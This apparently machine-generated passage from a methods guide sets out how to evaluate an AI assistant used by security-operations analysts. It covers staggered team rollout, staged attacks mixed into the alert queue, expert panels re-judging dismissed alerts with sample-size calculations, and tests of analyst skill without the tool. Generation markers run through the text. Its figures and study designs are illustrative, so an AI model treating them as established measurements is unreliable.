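Managers may accept a staggered rollout more readily than a permanent control group because every team eventually gets the tool. A wave of phishing in week 10 would reach teams with and without the AI, whereas researchers using a simple before-and-after comparison might blame the tool for the extra misses. Giving the tool to whole teams at once also keeps shared notes within one condition, as long as teams don't pass tickets to each other.

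The intention-to-treat rule counts all of a team's cases as AI cases from its start date, even those where nobody opened the tool. The analysis also has to allow for differences between teams. With only eight teams, one unusually good team can shift the result, even if the teams close 100,000 alerts between them.

#### Slip in cases with known answers

Researchers can stage an attack on a dedicated computer and let the alert enter the normal queue. They should add harmless cases that resemble the attacks, and tell staff that test cases will appear, but not when. Someone outside the team has to know about each test, so that nobody shuts down a working system or alarms a customer. Researchers should show staff the AI's actual advice, without planting errors in it.

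With one staged attack per analyst every two weeks, the study collects 400 judgements, half of them with the AI. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10% with 80% power takes about 196 judgements in each condition if the judgements are independent. These won't be independent, because people and teams differ, so 400 is a minimum.

#### Re-judge the cases that analysts dismissed

Staged attacks include only the kinds that researchers thought of. To find other attacks that the teams missed, a panel of experienced analysts has to re-examine real closed cases, including those the teams called harmless. Checking only escalated cases would find false alarms but no missed attacks.

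Suppose analysts dismiss 100,000 alerts during the study, and 200 of those (0.2%) were attacks. The chance that a random sample of *n* dismissed alerts contains at least one of them is about:

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

| Alerts re-judged | Missed attacks expected in the sample | Chance of finding none | If none found, attacks that could remain (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6 | 55% | about 1,000 |
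| 1,500 | 3 | 5% | about 200 |
| 5,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | about 60 |

A check of 300 alerts that finds nothing therefore gives very little reassurance. At five minutes each, 1,500 alerts take 125 hours, which a company could manage. But comparing work with and without the AI takes far longer. To detect a fall in the miss rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, the panel would have to re-judge about 23,500 alerts in each condition, or roughly 3,900 hours in total.

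The panel can save most of that time by concentrating on the riskiest dismissals. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 alerts were severe or involved important machines, and these contain 150 of the 200 missed attacks, a rate of 3%. To detect a fall to 1.5%, the panel would need to review about 1,500 alerts in each condition, which would take around 255 hours in all. The rule for picking risky alerts must be the same with and without the AI. It also shouldn't depend on the AI's verdict, or the panel will overlook attacks that both the analyst and the AI dismissed.

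The panel should also check a random sample of the other 95,000, because the AI may cause misses where nobody expects them. If it checks 950, each missed attack it finds represents about 100 missed attacks among the 95,000.

Panel members should see the original alert and logs, but not the closing report, which may contain the AI's text. The company may have to save those logs before its systems delete them. Mixing in escalated cases and staged attacks keeps the panel attentive and shows how much it misses. If the panel recognises only 80% of the staged attacks, it has probably overlooked some real ones too.

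The panel's false alarms matter even more. If the panel wrongly labels 1% of harmless alerts as attacks, a random sample of 1,500 alerts will produce about 15 false alarms and three real missed attacks. So someone has to investigate each apparent miss fully before it counts.

#### Test people without the AI

Analysts who rely on a tool may lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes or to work when it fails. Near the end of the university study, one analyst told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That may be a sensible way to work, but a team should know how well that analyst would work without it.

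All analysts can judge 20 prepared cases before the first team gets the AI, then 20 new cases of similar difficulty every two months, always without the AI's help. Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 71% in teams that have the AI, and rises from 75% to 77% in teams still waiting for it. The estimated loss is 6 points, not 4, because the teams with the AI would probably have improved by 2 points without it. With 20 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so a company would need several rounds of testing or more teams.

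Skill may also fade too slowly for a 20-week study to detect, and after week 16 every team has the AI. The company can continue to run occasional AI-free shifts, chosen at random, and track how many staged attacks the analysts miss. New recruits need a separate study, since someone who has used the AI from the first day may never have learned to investigate an alert alone. To find out whether early practice without the AI matters, the company could randomly assign recruits to start with it or get it after three months, then test everyone without it at the end of the year.
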